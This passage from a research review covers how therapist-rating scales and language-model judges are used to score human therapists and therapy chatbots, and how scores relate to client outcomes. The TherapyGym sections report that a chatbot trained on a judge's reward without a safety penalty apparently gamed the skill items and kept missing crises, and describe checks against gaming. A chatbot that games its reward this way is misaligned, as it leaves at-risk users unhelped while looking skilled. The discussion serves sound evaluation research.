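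The outcome measures have limits too. Sly Saint (2019), a critic on an online forum, objected that they were "still only questionnaires", and quoted the paper's admissions that it could not address long-term improvement and that unmeasured patient factors probably affected outcomes. The unmeasured factors are a more serious problem than the questionnaires, because depression and anxiety are largely matters of how people feel, which people can report themselves.

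A companion study, *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2020), examined what patients said in about 34,000 cases. Its model, trained on 340 labelled transcripts, matched human agreement on three of five categories. Patients who made more statements against change were less likely to improve, consistent with research on motivational interviewing. Patients who used more change talk were more likely to improve, but Magill and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of change talk and outcome. The categories differ, since change talk here included exploring one's own thoughts and feelings. Beginning to feel better may also have led patients to talk more hopefully.

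### Questions, reflections and empathy

Zhang and colleagues had a smaller sample (2,974 sessions with 610 clients and 48 therapists), but they could separate differences between therapists from differences within one therapist's caseload. Clients filled in a distress questionnaire at intake and at each session. Their average score fell from 1.88 to 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4, a large improvement.

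The table shows how each skill related to distress at the last session, after adjusting for distress at intake. A negative coefficient means that more of the skill was associated with less distress.

| Skill | Between therapists (95% interval) | Within therapists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.004) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Reflections | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
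| Empathy | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.03) |

Therapists who generally asked more open questions or reflected more had clients who finished with less distress. But when a therapist used these skills more with some clients than with others, the clients who got more of them did no better. Uhl and colleagues found the reverse pattern for CBT skills. Zhang and colleagues essentially attribute their result to responsiveness, meaning that therapists adjust to what each client needs, but they didn't measure those needs.

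The contrast may not be real. For reflections, the intervals for the between-therapist and within-therapist links overlap heavily, so the study gives little evidence that the two links differ. The intervals for both significant results also barely exclude zero, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six associations. Having thousands of sessions doesn't help much here, because the comparison between therapists still includes only 48 therapists.

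If the between-therapist results are right, they matter more than coefficients of 0.08 and 0.09 suggest. Therapists account for about 5% of the variation in outcomes, so by a rough calculation, a coefficient of 0.09 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between how much therapists reflect and how well their clients do on average. A skill could therefore explain very little about how individual clients do and still explain a fair amount about why some therapists get better results.

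The link with reflections seemed to come mainly from complex reflections, which add meaning to what the client said. Simple reflections alone had no significant link. Both people and software easily confuse the two types, so Zhang and colleagues merged them in the main analysis. They also tested whether the relationships were curved, as Barber's work on drug counselling suggested for adherence, and found no significant evidence of a curve.

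Rated empathy did not predict improvement in either comparison, but as in the trials of motivational interviewing, the empathy scores varied too little to predict much. Therapists did score lower for empathy with clients who had been more distressed at intake, so the client's condition seems to have influenced the therapist's score. Therapists may find it harder to show understanding to very distressed clients, or the software may misread those conversations.

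Open questions and reflections had no such link with distress at intake. This makes it less likely that the results arose because therapists who reflect more see less distressed clients. But Zhang and colleagues go too far when they take it as a sign that hidden differences between clients are unlikely to explain their results. It doesn't rule out differences in clients' motivation, which may not show up in intake distress, or in therapists' experience and warmth.

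### Twenty million messages

The largest of these studies used messages from Talkspace, an app where clients and licensed therapists can write to each other without being online at the same time. Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, analysed about 20.6 million messages from 166,644 clients and 4,973 therapists. A model the team had trained earlier sorted the messages by type of intervention and by topic.

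The researchers tested how well all these measures together predicted three outcomes. They report the results as a multiple *R*, the correlation between an outcome and the best prediction from all the measures combined.

| Outcome | Multiple *R* | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks in counselling | 0.43 | 18% |
| Satisfaction with treatment | 0.46 | 21% |
| Change in depression score | 0.13 | 1.7% |

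The content of the messages therefore predicted fairly well whether clients stayed and were satisfied, but poorly whether their depression improved. Anyone who validated a rating system on satisfaction alone would greatly overestimate how well it works for symptoms. Even the figure for weeks in counselling is hard to interpret, because clients who stay longer have time to discuss different things.

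A multiple *R* of 0.13 is also less impressive than an ordinary correlation of the same size, because it uses every category at once. With so many clients, chance is not a plausible explanation. The result suggests that small samples and closely supervised therapists don't fully explain the weak correlations in earlier research, since Talkspace had neither and the link with symptoms was still weak.

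More supportive counselling was associated with better outcomes, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings on questions and reflections. However, the two teams share several members, most of whom have a commercial interest in this kind of software.

### Company ties

The 2020 study of typed CBT had seven authors, all employed by Ieso Digital Health, which runs the service. The American Psychiatric Association's summary lists Ewbank's affiliation as the University of Cambridge instead, so its readers would not learn of the connection. In Postelnicu's *Ieso Digital Health applies deep learning to clinical data*, Ewbank says the study demonstrates "the potential of Ieso's data set".

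Four of the counselling-centre study's eight authors, including Imel, own shares in Lyssn, which develops software for evaluating therapy sessions. One of the four, Shrikanth Narayanan, is also chief scientist and co-founder of Behavioral Signals, which makes software for detecting emotion and behaviour. Most of the Talkspace study's authors worked for Lyssn, and one worked for Talkspace. Lyssn's *New JAMA Network Open Publication w/Talkspace* describes the study as the product of a partnership between the two companies.

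These ties are not evidence that anyone distorted a result. Few people outside such companies have millions of therapy messages to study, and the companies published their results even though the effects were small. But the pattern of findings deserves some caution. The company that sells CBT found that CBT techniques were associated with improvement. Imel, who has long argued that what therapies share matters more than their techniques, helped write two studies that found an association between supportive skills and improvement. Both findings may be correct for the services studied. The usual remedy is for an independent team to repeat the analysis, which is difficult when the transcripts are confidential.

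### Language models as raters of human therapists

The earlier systems needed hundreds of hand-labelled sessions before they could score anything. A language model can work from written instructions, so researchers can try out a different scale in an afternoon. They still have to check the scores against some standard, and recent studies have chosen quite different ones.

The most obvious way to check machine ratings is to compare them with human ones. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study by Li and colleagues in which several models rated the alliance in 859 online counselling sessions. Ratings from the best model, GPT-4 with detailed guidelines, had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of human experts.

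*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of check to CBT for people with serious mental illness. It used a 60-item scale written for the treatment of psychosis, in which each item essentially rates whether the therapist acted appropriately. Two expert supervisors scored 30 full sessions, including 10 that both scored. The researchers used fairly small models that could run on their own computers, so that patients' words stayed on site.

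The researchers' preferred method scored the ten parts of the scale one at a time. The model picked out relevant passages from the transcript, compared them with the item, and then gave a mark. This worked better than scoring all 60 items at once with the model they chose, but only about as well with a larger model, so dividing up the task may not help with every model.

The chosen model agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two experts agreed with each other at 0.71. Because the model's errors in each direction nearly cancelled out, its estimate of how often therapists acted appropriately was almost exactly right on average. It could therefore be useful for auditing a whole clinic but unreliable for judging a particular therapist's session. The model's results may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best of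 many set-ups using the same 30 sessions.

Pillai and colleagues also applied the model to 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which one therapist gave some patients CBT and others supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored significantly higher on four of five groups of specific skills, all except guided discovery, which human raters also find hard to judge. In the original study, scores for social skills training rose from 1.3 to 3.2 out of 6 in the two weeks when the manual called for it.

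These are good tests of whether the model can recognise the treatment. Trials have made equivalent checks since the 1980s, and the limitation is the same, because the researchers didn't test whether patients improved more when the model gave higher scores. They describe fidelity as a critical determinant of good outcomes and adherence as one of the strongest predictors, but the meta-analyses of adult therapy contradict this.

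The model also wrote feedback for therapists, which three mental health experts rated 4.6 out of 5 for how easily a therapist could act on it. But the experts hardly agreed on which of two versions of the feedback was better. Nobody tested whether therapists improved after reading the feedback. Pillai and colleagues warn against using the system to make decisions about a clinician's competence or employment without human review.

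### The client's next remark

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to score each therapist turn for empathy and exploration (attempts to learn more about the client's experience), and each client turn for emotion and how much the client disclosed. They checked the scores against human raters and the client's next turn. The sessions came from a commercial archive and were professionally transcribed, which avoids errors in automatic transcription.

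The models' agreement with trained psychology students ranged from an ICC of 0.60 to 0.81, similar to the students' agreement with one another. But Chen and colleagues stress that the students were not clinicians. Overall agreement varied only from 0.71 to 0.80 across the six models they tried, which ranged from cheap ones to some of the most capable then available. They credit their careful prompts for this consistency. Another possible explanation is that the students' disagreements with one another kept any model from agreeing with them much more closely.

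Clients disclosed slightly more after a therapist's turn that was more empathic or exploratory (coefficient 0.086 for each). They also expressed more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression (0.118 after empathy and 0.078 after exploration) and slightly less enjoyment. The largest of these coefficients explains only about 1.4% of the variation. The strength of the bond in the previous session had no clear link with disclosure or negative emotion.

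The analysis compared moments within each client's sessions, so lasting differences between clients can't explain the results. But the topic being discussed could explain them, because the analysis, like Apodaca and colleagues' study of affirmations, did not account for what the client had said just before the therapist spoke. A client who is talking about her father's death will probably keep sounding sad whether or not the therapist responds with sympathy.

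It is also unclear whether more sadness is good or bad. Many therapists would welcome it as a sign that the client feels safe enough to face something painful. A grader who wanted clients to sound happier by the end of the conversation would mark the same therapist down. Only data on clients' later symptoms could help settle this, and Chen and colleagues had none. The study also had only 37 clients, fewer than many of the old hand-coded trials. Its 119,233 client turns came from an average of more than 40 sessions with each client.

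### A score checked against later symptoms

Eberhardt and colleagues did compare their scores with later symptoms, but they scored the patient's engagement, not the therapist's skill. They used 1,131 sessions from 155 patients and 95 therapists at a German training clinic. ChatGPT helped them write 120 questions, such as how much effort the patient puts into therapeutic activities between sessions. A small language model answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100 for every segment of every transcript, which took about 60 hours.

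The researchers then kept the eight questions that best matched questionnaires filled in by patients and therapists and also met basic standards for a scale. Most of the eight concern homework or other effort between sessions. The model had no record of what patients did at home, so it must have relied on what they said about it.

Patients with higher engagement scores reported more motivation (*r* = 0.41) and a better alliance (0.38), and had fewer symptoms at the twenty-fifth session (−0.30). The correlation with symptoms is stronger than most correlations between therapist skill and outcome. But the researchers used the same measures to choose the questions, which inflates the correlations. When they chose the questions using some patients and tested them on others, the link with symptoms was still significant, but barely (coefficient −0.18, 95% interval −0.34 to −0.01).

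Eberhardt and colleagues report excellent reliability (0.95), but this means only that the eight answers rise and fall together. One model answering eight similar questions about the same text would probably produce that result even if its answers were wrong. They did not compare the scores with those of human raters. Their analysis of symptoms accounted for differences between therapists but apparently not for how ill patients were at the start, so patients with milder problems may have found it easier to do their homework.

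### What large samples can settle

The studies differ most in what they used to check the machine's scores.

| Study | Clients | Human raters | Something else | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewbank and colleagues | 14,899 | A psychologist's labels, used for training | Attendance | Reliable improvement |
| Zhang and colleagues | 610 | MISC coders | None | Distress at last session |
| Imel and colleagues | 166,644 | In earlier training | Weeks in counselling, satisfaction | Change in depression |
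| Pillai and colleagues | 45, plus 22 in the separate trial | Two experts | Type and week of treatment | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 37 | Trained students | Client's next turn | None |
| Eberhardt and colleagues | 155 | None | Motivation, alliance and effort | Symptoms at session 25 |

The older systems have better evidence on outcomes, although the newer models are much better at interpreting transcripts. Researchers could fairly easily get such evidence for current language models by running them on the older collections of transcripts, which already have symptom scores.

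Large samples solve the problem of statistical power. With about 15,000 patients, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.023. Having many sessions per therapist also helps stabilize scores. Zhang and colleagues had an average of 62 sessions per therapist, about five times as many as a reliable competence score requires.

But a large sample makes a misleading association just as precise as a real one. Suppose technique does nothing, but easier patients receive more of it and recover more often, creating a correlation of 0.06 between technique and recovery. A study of 90 patients would usually miss this correlation, while a study of 15,000 would almost always find it, with a narrow confidence interval and a tiny *p*-value, but still wouldn't show whether technique helps.

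*Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Client Distress From Session Recordings* describes models trained on 2,630 recordings from 795 clients to predict clients' symptoms directly from transcripts. This method uses no rating scales, so it doesn't rely on what raters think good therapy sounds like. However, a model can predict distress from a client's complaints about sleep without detecting anything about the therapist, so even an accurate prediction wouldn't measure the therapist's skill.

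Testing whether more technique in one session is followed by improvement before the next would give better evidence about cause. Researchers could do this in the Ieso service, where patients filled in questionnaires before every session. Studies of cognitive therapy have done it with a few dozen patients. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study session-by-session change but had too few consecutive recordings, since only 205 clients had six or more.

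Random assignment would be better still. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could eventually prompt therapists during a session to use more or less of a particular skill. If a service randomly chose which therapists received prompts, and tracked symptoms separately, it could test whether the extra questions or reflections helped. Such a trial might need several thousand patients to detect an effect as small as these studies suggest. That was impractical with human raters but is feasible for a service the size of Ieso or Talkspace.

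## Chatbots graded and trained on therapist scales

Software that scores therapists' sessions can score chatbot conversations just as easily. Researchers now use the CTRS and the MITI to compare chatbots with one another and with human clinicians, and some also train chatbots on the scores.

### The CTRS as a reward

TherapyGym, which Huang and colleagues built at Stanford, uses the CTRS both to grade and to train a chatbot therapist. The therapist is Qwen3-4B, a small open language model given a two-sentence instruction to act as a CBT therapist and be concise. A second model plays the patient from a written profile. One patient believes he is worthless, is stuck building a website, and suspects the project isn't worth continuing. The researchers started with 106 profiles and used software to expand them to 13,093.

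After ten turns, five from each side, a model judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reads the conversation and marks all eleven CTRS items from 0 to 6. It also checks for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious trouble with daily functioning. The reward for the conversation is:

reward = Σ *wᵢ* × (CTRS*ᵢ* ÷ 6) − Σ *λⱼ* × *Vⱼ*

The first sum covers nine CTRS items, each with a weight *w* of 1. The second covers the four safety failures. *V* is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the penalty *λ* is 0.1. A conversation that scores 3 on all nine items but fails to address a crisis gets 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4.

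Taken literally, this formula gives safety very little weight. One extra point on one item adds 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for a missed crisis. But the researchers also describe the reward as an average, and they found that a penalty of 0.2 often made it negative early in training, which fits an average better than a sum. If the first sum is divided by nine, the penalty for a missed crisis cancels more than five extra points.

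The reward leaves out guided discovery and the application of techniques because the clinicians who rated the conversations agreed too little about them. It makes sense not to train on ratings that are mostly noise, but guided discovery is central to cognitive therapy, and the evidence for dropping it is thin. Only 23 conversations had two raters, and the 95% interval for agreement on guided discovery runs from about −0.2 to 0.7.

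In each round of training, the model holds four conversations with each of 16 patients. The training method compares the four rewards for each patient and makes the wording of the higher-reward conversations more likely. The run took 280 rounds, or 17,920 scored conversations, and cost about $700 over less than four and a half hours.

### Before and after training

Two clinicians on the research team rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. Their average over the nine items, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57. The judge's average rose from 0.16 to 0.59.

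On a full CTRS form, the clinicians' averages would come to about 10 and 38 out of 66. Therapists in the Beck Community Initiative went from about 20 to 39, so the trained chatbot ended with about the same score as they did, just short of the pass mark of 40. That is impressive for such a small model, though it only had to sustain this standard for five replies.

The clinicians also found fewer safety failures after training. The average rate across the four types fell from 38% to 20%, and the share of conversations in which the chatbot failed to address a crisis fell from half to a fifth.

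A second version, trained without the safety penalty, is more worrying. The judge's average score for its CBT skills rose almost as much, more than tripling to 0.53. But the judge found that it failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 60% before training and 10% for the version trained with the penalty. The judge flags too many crises, and clinicians had agreed with only 21 of its 52 flags in an earlier test. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but this version still got no better at responding to patients who might be in danger. Huang and colleagues suggest that, without the penalty, a model may game the skill items.

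All of the trained chatbot's patients were simulated, so the researchers could not test whether it improves anyone's symptoms. They state that their results do not show that it helps real patients.

### Checks against gaming

The chatbot may have learned only what raises one particular judge's scores. The researchers first tested whether superficial changes could raise them. In 320 conversations, they inserted CBT phrases into two or three of the therapist's turns, which increased the average number of such phrases from 1.9 to 6.4. The average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Lengthening the same turns without the jargon gave 0.227. So the judge doesn't simply reward jargon or length. But the researchers chose these two changes themselves, and training can find others that nobody thought to test.

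They also changed the rater and the simulated patient, and looked at the two items that the reward had left out.

| Check | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge used in training | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini as judge | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| A clinician from outside the project | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| First new patient simulator | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Second new patient simulator | 0.16 | 0.62 |
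| Guided discovery, second new simulator | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Application of techniques, second new simulator | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The clinicians' ratings are the strongest evidence that training didn't mainly exploit the judge's mistakes. If it had, the judge's scores would have risen much more than the clinicians'. The outside clinician rated only 20 conversations, but the gap was very large.

The gains on the two omitted items could mean that the chatbot learned cognitive therapy in general rather than nine separate skills, or they could be a halo effect. Guided discovery showed one of the largest gains, although the clinicians agreed least on that item.

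The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate human CBT therapists' replies in real transcripts, and its score fell from 0.20 to 0.14. This may be because a human therapist has an hour to set an agenda, ask for feedback and assign homework, so most individual replies do none of these. A chatbot with five replies has to fit them all in to score well, and a real patient might find that exhausting.

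### Outscoring a psychiatrist

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with an addiction psychiatrist at a hospital in Bengaluru. The researchers recorded and transcribed 34 of the psychiatrist's MI sessions with patients. For each of the psychiatrist's turns after the opening exchanges, they gave a language model the conversation up to that point and had it write its own reply. Two coders then scored the real sessions and the models' versions on the MITI.

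| Measure | Psychiatrist | Three best models | "Good" standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96% to 99% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 | 2 |
| Median words per turn | 7 | 27 to 46 | None |

In a ranking that also penalised long replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist for 7.

At one point, a patient whose father drank heavily says he never smoked or drank until he graduated, because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist says, "Okay." Gemini's version calls this a very conscious choice to go in a different direction from his father. A MITI coder can count that as a complex reflection, while "Okay" gets no credit. But the patient hadn't said he was reacting to his father, and he may have wanted only a sign that the psychiatrist was listening. Jha and colleagues concede that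 the models' advantage may be a "measurement artefact" for this reason.

The advantage mostly disappeared when a psychiatrist had unlimited time. The researchers also wrote 96 example conversations in which she composed the best replies she could, and only the strongest language models matched her. She was one of the two coders, so she may have recognised her own work.

The models' longer turns matter too. The patients' turns had a median of about 19 words, so the models would have done roughly 60% to 70% of the talking. The older MISC measures the counsellor's share of talking time, but the MITI does not.

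The biggest limitation is that each patient was answering the psychiatrist, so the transcripts can't show how anyone would respond to the models. The models' largest advantages were on complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio. In Magill and colleagues' meta-analysis, these measures had little or no link with clients' share of change talk.

The models also had a human therapist's lead to follow. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) sorted therapists' turns into ten types, such as questioning, interpreting and teaching a skill. They found that three recent models behaved quite differently when they ran a session from the start than when they continued a human therapist's. Jha and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o held whole 45-minute conversations with actors and averaged only 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on the MITI's two global scores. That study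 also used a simpler prompt, so running the whole conversation may not fully explain the lower scores.

### Less confrontation, less persistence

When a client argues against change, MI counsellors should neither argue back nor drop the subject. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, tested whether training a model to avoid one of these mistakes would lead it to make the other.

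The researchers scored replies on goal persistence, which is how well a reply keeps the conversation on the change the client came to consider, and relational attunement, which is how well it respects the client's position and freedom to choose. They trained models on pairs of replies, one good and one bad. In some training sets the bad reply was confrontational, and in others it gave up on the goal. A judge from a different family of models then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's at 142 points where a real client had argued against change.

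Penalising confrontation made Qwen3-8B's replies more attuned but less persistent. They won 61% of comparisons on attunement and 40% on persistence, where 50% would mean no change. Persistence fell to about the same level in two other models, but only one of them became significantly more attuned. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B move further from its original behaviour, it won 73% on attunement and 26% on persistence. Penalising replies that gave up on the goal made little difference, because such replies were already rare.

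In one example, a client says he drinks five or six beers over a whole evening, not in a row. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about it. The trained model calls his remark "a good point" and agrees that how he drinks matters more than the total. Many clients would prefer the trained model's reply, but it drops the concern about his drinking that led to this exchange. A reward based only on the number of confrontations would count the change only as an improvement.

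A model can become more attuned without becoming less persistent. When the researchers simply instructed the original model to roll with resistance, it won 81% of comparisons on attunement, and its persistence did not drop significantly. The loss of persistence seems to come from training against one kind of mistake.

It is less clear that the loss would harm clients. Three trained human coders barely agreed about persistence (an average kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement). In real sessions, the judge gave slightly higher persistence scores to counsellors whom experts had rated as poor. Those counsellors were probably pushing their clients, so some of what the models lost may have been pushiness.

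### Clients who cooperate too easily

Simulated clients can make a chatbot look better than it is. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these clients often stop resisting after a few turns and go along with whatever the counsellor suggests. The researchers therefore built a simulator whose clients can become defensive when the counsellor touches on a painful belief. For comparison, they used cooperative clients based on the same earlier simulator that TherapyGym adapted.

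A model judge scored conversations that each of 19 counsellor models had with both kinds of client, using several scales, including the CTRS. With resistant clients, four general-purpose models had CTRS scores between 7.9 and 9.3, while eleven existing counselling models scored between 1.0 and 5.8. All four general-purpose models scored higher with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. Human therapists, by contrast, tend to get lower ratings when their clients are less motivated.

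Qin and colleagues think the judge was rewarding avoidance. With resistant clients, the general-purpose models mostly explained psychological ideas and asked for information, which kept the clients cooperative without dealing with what they were resisting. If this is right, using such scores as a reward is a serious problem, because a chatbot could learn to keep every conversation comfortable.

The evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. Keeping a client cooperative is partly what a good counsellor does, and MI specifically teaches counsellors not to argue. Human experts rated only six models, none of them a general-purpose model working alone, yet the researchers say these ratings directly contradict the judge's rankings. Among those six, the model with the judge's highest CTRS score, one of the researchers' own, also had the best human ratings. A fair test would have the experts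 rate the general-purpose models too.

### Trials that measured fidelity or symptoms

None of these studies tracked what happened to users afterwards, though some chatbot trials have. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 participants, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly. That is good evidence that a chatbot can help, but the trial doesn't seem to have tested whether conversations that scored higher on a therapist scale helped more. The same paper cites a finding that only 16% of chatbots based on language models had undergone rigorous tests of clinical efficacy.

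Other trials have checked fidelity without measuring a clinical outcome. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* describes 18 adults who role-played coaching sessions with a chatbot, a novice human coach and an older scripted program. An expert coded the sessions with the MISC, and the participants rated their own motivation to change. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, checked a chatbot's fidelity in a pilot with 23 smokers, who gave their opinions of the chatbot after four weeks. A pilot of that size could have detected only a very strong link between fidelity and smoking, even if it had tracked smoking carefully.

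The closest thing to a study of both is *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), from Limbic, a company that sells software for steering language models in therapy. In the study, 227 people had a live session with a plain language model, the same model steered by Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Clinicians rated the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS. The steered models scored 43% higher than the plain ones, and also higher than the human therapists. But the participants' own ratings showed no significant difference between the AI and the human therapists. This disagreement matters because clients' ratings of the alliance have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts' ratings of competence.

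The researchers also studied 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the steering software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Greater exposure was also associated with higher ratings of clinical quality.

One would expect this pattern if better-rated conversations help people, but nobody assigned the exposure at random. The software is most active during structured therapy sessions, so people who kept attending them got more exposure, and they may have been more motivated from the start. Some were also seeing a human therapist. Studies of human therapists have had the same problem for decades.

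### Whether the human findings carry over to chatbots

The correlations from human therapists may understate how useful the scales are for chatbots, because chatbots' scores vary much more than those of therapists in trials. Huang and colleagues tested eight language models as therapists. The models' average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.83, equivalent to about 19 to 55 points on a full CTRS form, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. In the Beck Community Initiative, therapists' underlying averages probably had a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

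If chatbots' scores were spread twice as widely as those in the human studies, and the same linear relation held, a correlation of 0.17 would become 0.33. The scale would then be a reasonable way to screen out poor chatbots, though perhaps not to rank good ones.

Chatbots are also easier to measure than therapists. A developer can score thousands of a chatbot's conversations overnight, far more than a reliable score requires. Every chatbot can face the same simulated patients, so none scores higher because its patients were easier.

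But the correlation may depend on things true only of people. Human counsellors who reflect a lot may be more patient, for example. A language model can produce reflections on request, and nobody knows whether a model that does so has other qualities that help clients. Some of the correlation may also exist because clients who are already improving make their therapists look skilful, and that part wouldn't help a developer choose a chatbot.

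Chatbots also earn their scores differently from therapists. Baldo and colleagues found that language models ask far more questions than human therapists do and use common CBT techniques less. They described these differences without judging them and didn't measure outcomes. More questions may suit some users. But a chatbot and a therapist can get the same total score by doing quite different things, and the human studies only tested the therapist's way of earning it.

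### Choosing the best of sixteen

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a developer could gain if the human correlations did carry over. Suppose a developer has 16 candidate chatbots, scores each one and keeps the highest. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If scores and outcomes together follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, a candidate's expected outcome is *r* times its distance above the mean score, so:

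expected gain in outcome = 1.77 × *r*

The gain is 0.30 standard deviations using Power and colleagues' average correlation of 0.17 for competence, and 0.05 using their 0.03 from studies that accounted for the therapist. The table also shows the gain for other numbers of candidates, and for the correlation of 0.38 that Zarafonitis-Mueller and colleagues found for CBT with depressed clients.

| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in outcome, *r* = 0.03 | *r* = 0.17 | *r* = 0.38 |
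|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

A gain of 0.30 would be well worth running 16 evaluations, but no user would notice a gain of 0.05. The developer sees the same large rise in the score in both cases.

Even a gain of 0.30 is probably optimistic, for two reasons. The first is that the correlations come from human raters. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.56 between their judge's marks and clinicians' marks. If the judge's errors are unrelated to outcomes, the correlation of 0.17 shrinks to about 0.10, and the gain from 16 candidates falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

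The second is that the gain is in standard deviations of the candidates' average results, and those averages may hardly differ. Therapists account for only about 5% of the variation in client outcomes, so the standard deviation of their average results is about 0.22 of the standard deviation among clients. If chatbots differ as little as therapists do, a gain of 0.30 between chatbots would improve the average user's outcome by only about 0.07 of the standard deviation among users. Chatbots may well differ more than therapists do, since some are much worse than any licensed therapist.

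A developer could test the prediction by randomly assigning users to the highest-scoring chatbot or an average one and tracking their symptoms. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.30 would require about 350 users, and a gain of 0.05 would require about 12,600.

### How training breaks the assumptions

The arithmetic assumes that outcome is linearly related to score and that this relation doesn't change while the developer uses the score. Choosing among existing chatbots makes these assumptions somewhat less likely to hold, and training a chatbot on the score makes them much less likely to.

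With the second new simulator, training raised the average score of TherapyGym's model from 0.161 to 0.620. The untrained model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.068 between conversations, so the gain was nearly seven standard deviations. If those scores followed a bell curve, a developer would have to search more than a hundred billion of the untrained model's conversations to find one that scored 0.620.

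The formula gives no reliable prediction for a change that large. If *r* is 0.17 and the rise is seven standard deviations, outcomes should improve by more than one standard deviation. But if the rise is measured against the spread of CTRS scores among the Beck programme's clinicians, it is only about three standard deviations, and outcomes should improve by about half a standard deviation. There is no good evidence for either prediction.

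The trained model's total is still within the human range, so training doesn't always push scores beyond what researchers have studied. But some of the separate measures have gone well beyond that range. One model in the MITI benchmark, given only a prompt, made 8.7 reflections per question, more than four times the standard for good practice. The human studies can't show whether clients benefit from a counsellor who asks so few questions.

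Training can also change the relation between scores and outcomes. Picking the best of several existing chatbots leaves that relation as it was, but training reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that do nothing for the user. After only a two-day workshop, the probation counsellors in Miller and Mount's study gave more MI-consistent responses, but what their clients said didn't change. The TherapyGym model trained without a safety penalty improved its skill score but still missed crises. Adding the penalty fixed much of that problem, but the researchers had to think to include it.

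Even a slight curve in the relation between score and improvement would matter. Suppose a client's improvement, in standard deviations, is 0.17*z* − 0.05*z*², where *z* is how many standard deviations the score is above average. In an ordinary study this would look like a straight line with a correlation of 0.17, and a study would need about 1,500 clients to have a good chance of detecting the curve. Improvement peaks when the score is 1.7 standard deviations above average, which is close to the score expected from choosing the best of 16. At 3.4 standard deviations the benefit is gone, and at 5 the client is 0.4 standard deviations worse off than with an average score. Among human therapists, Barber's study suggested a curve of this general shape, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant curve.
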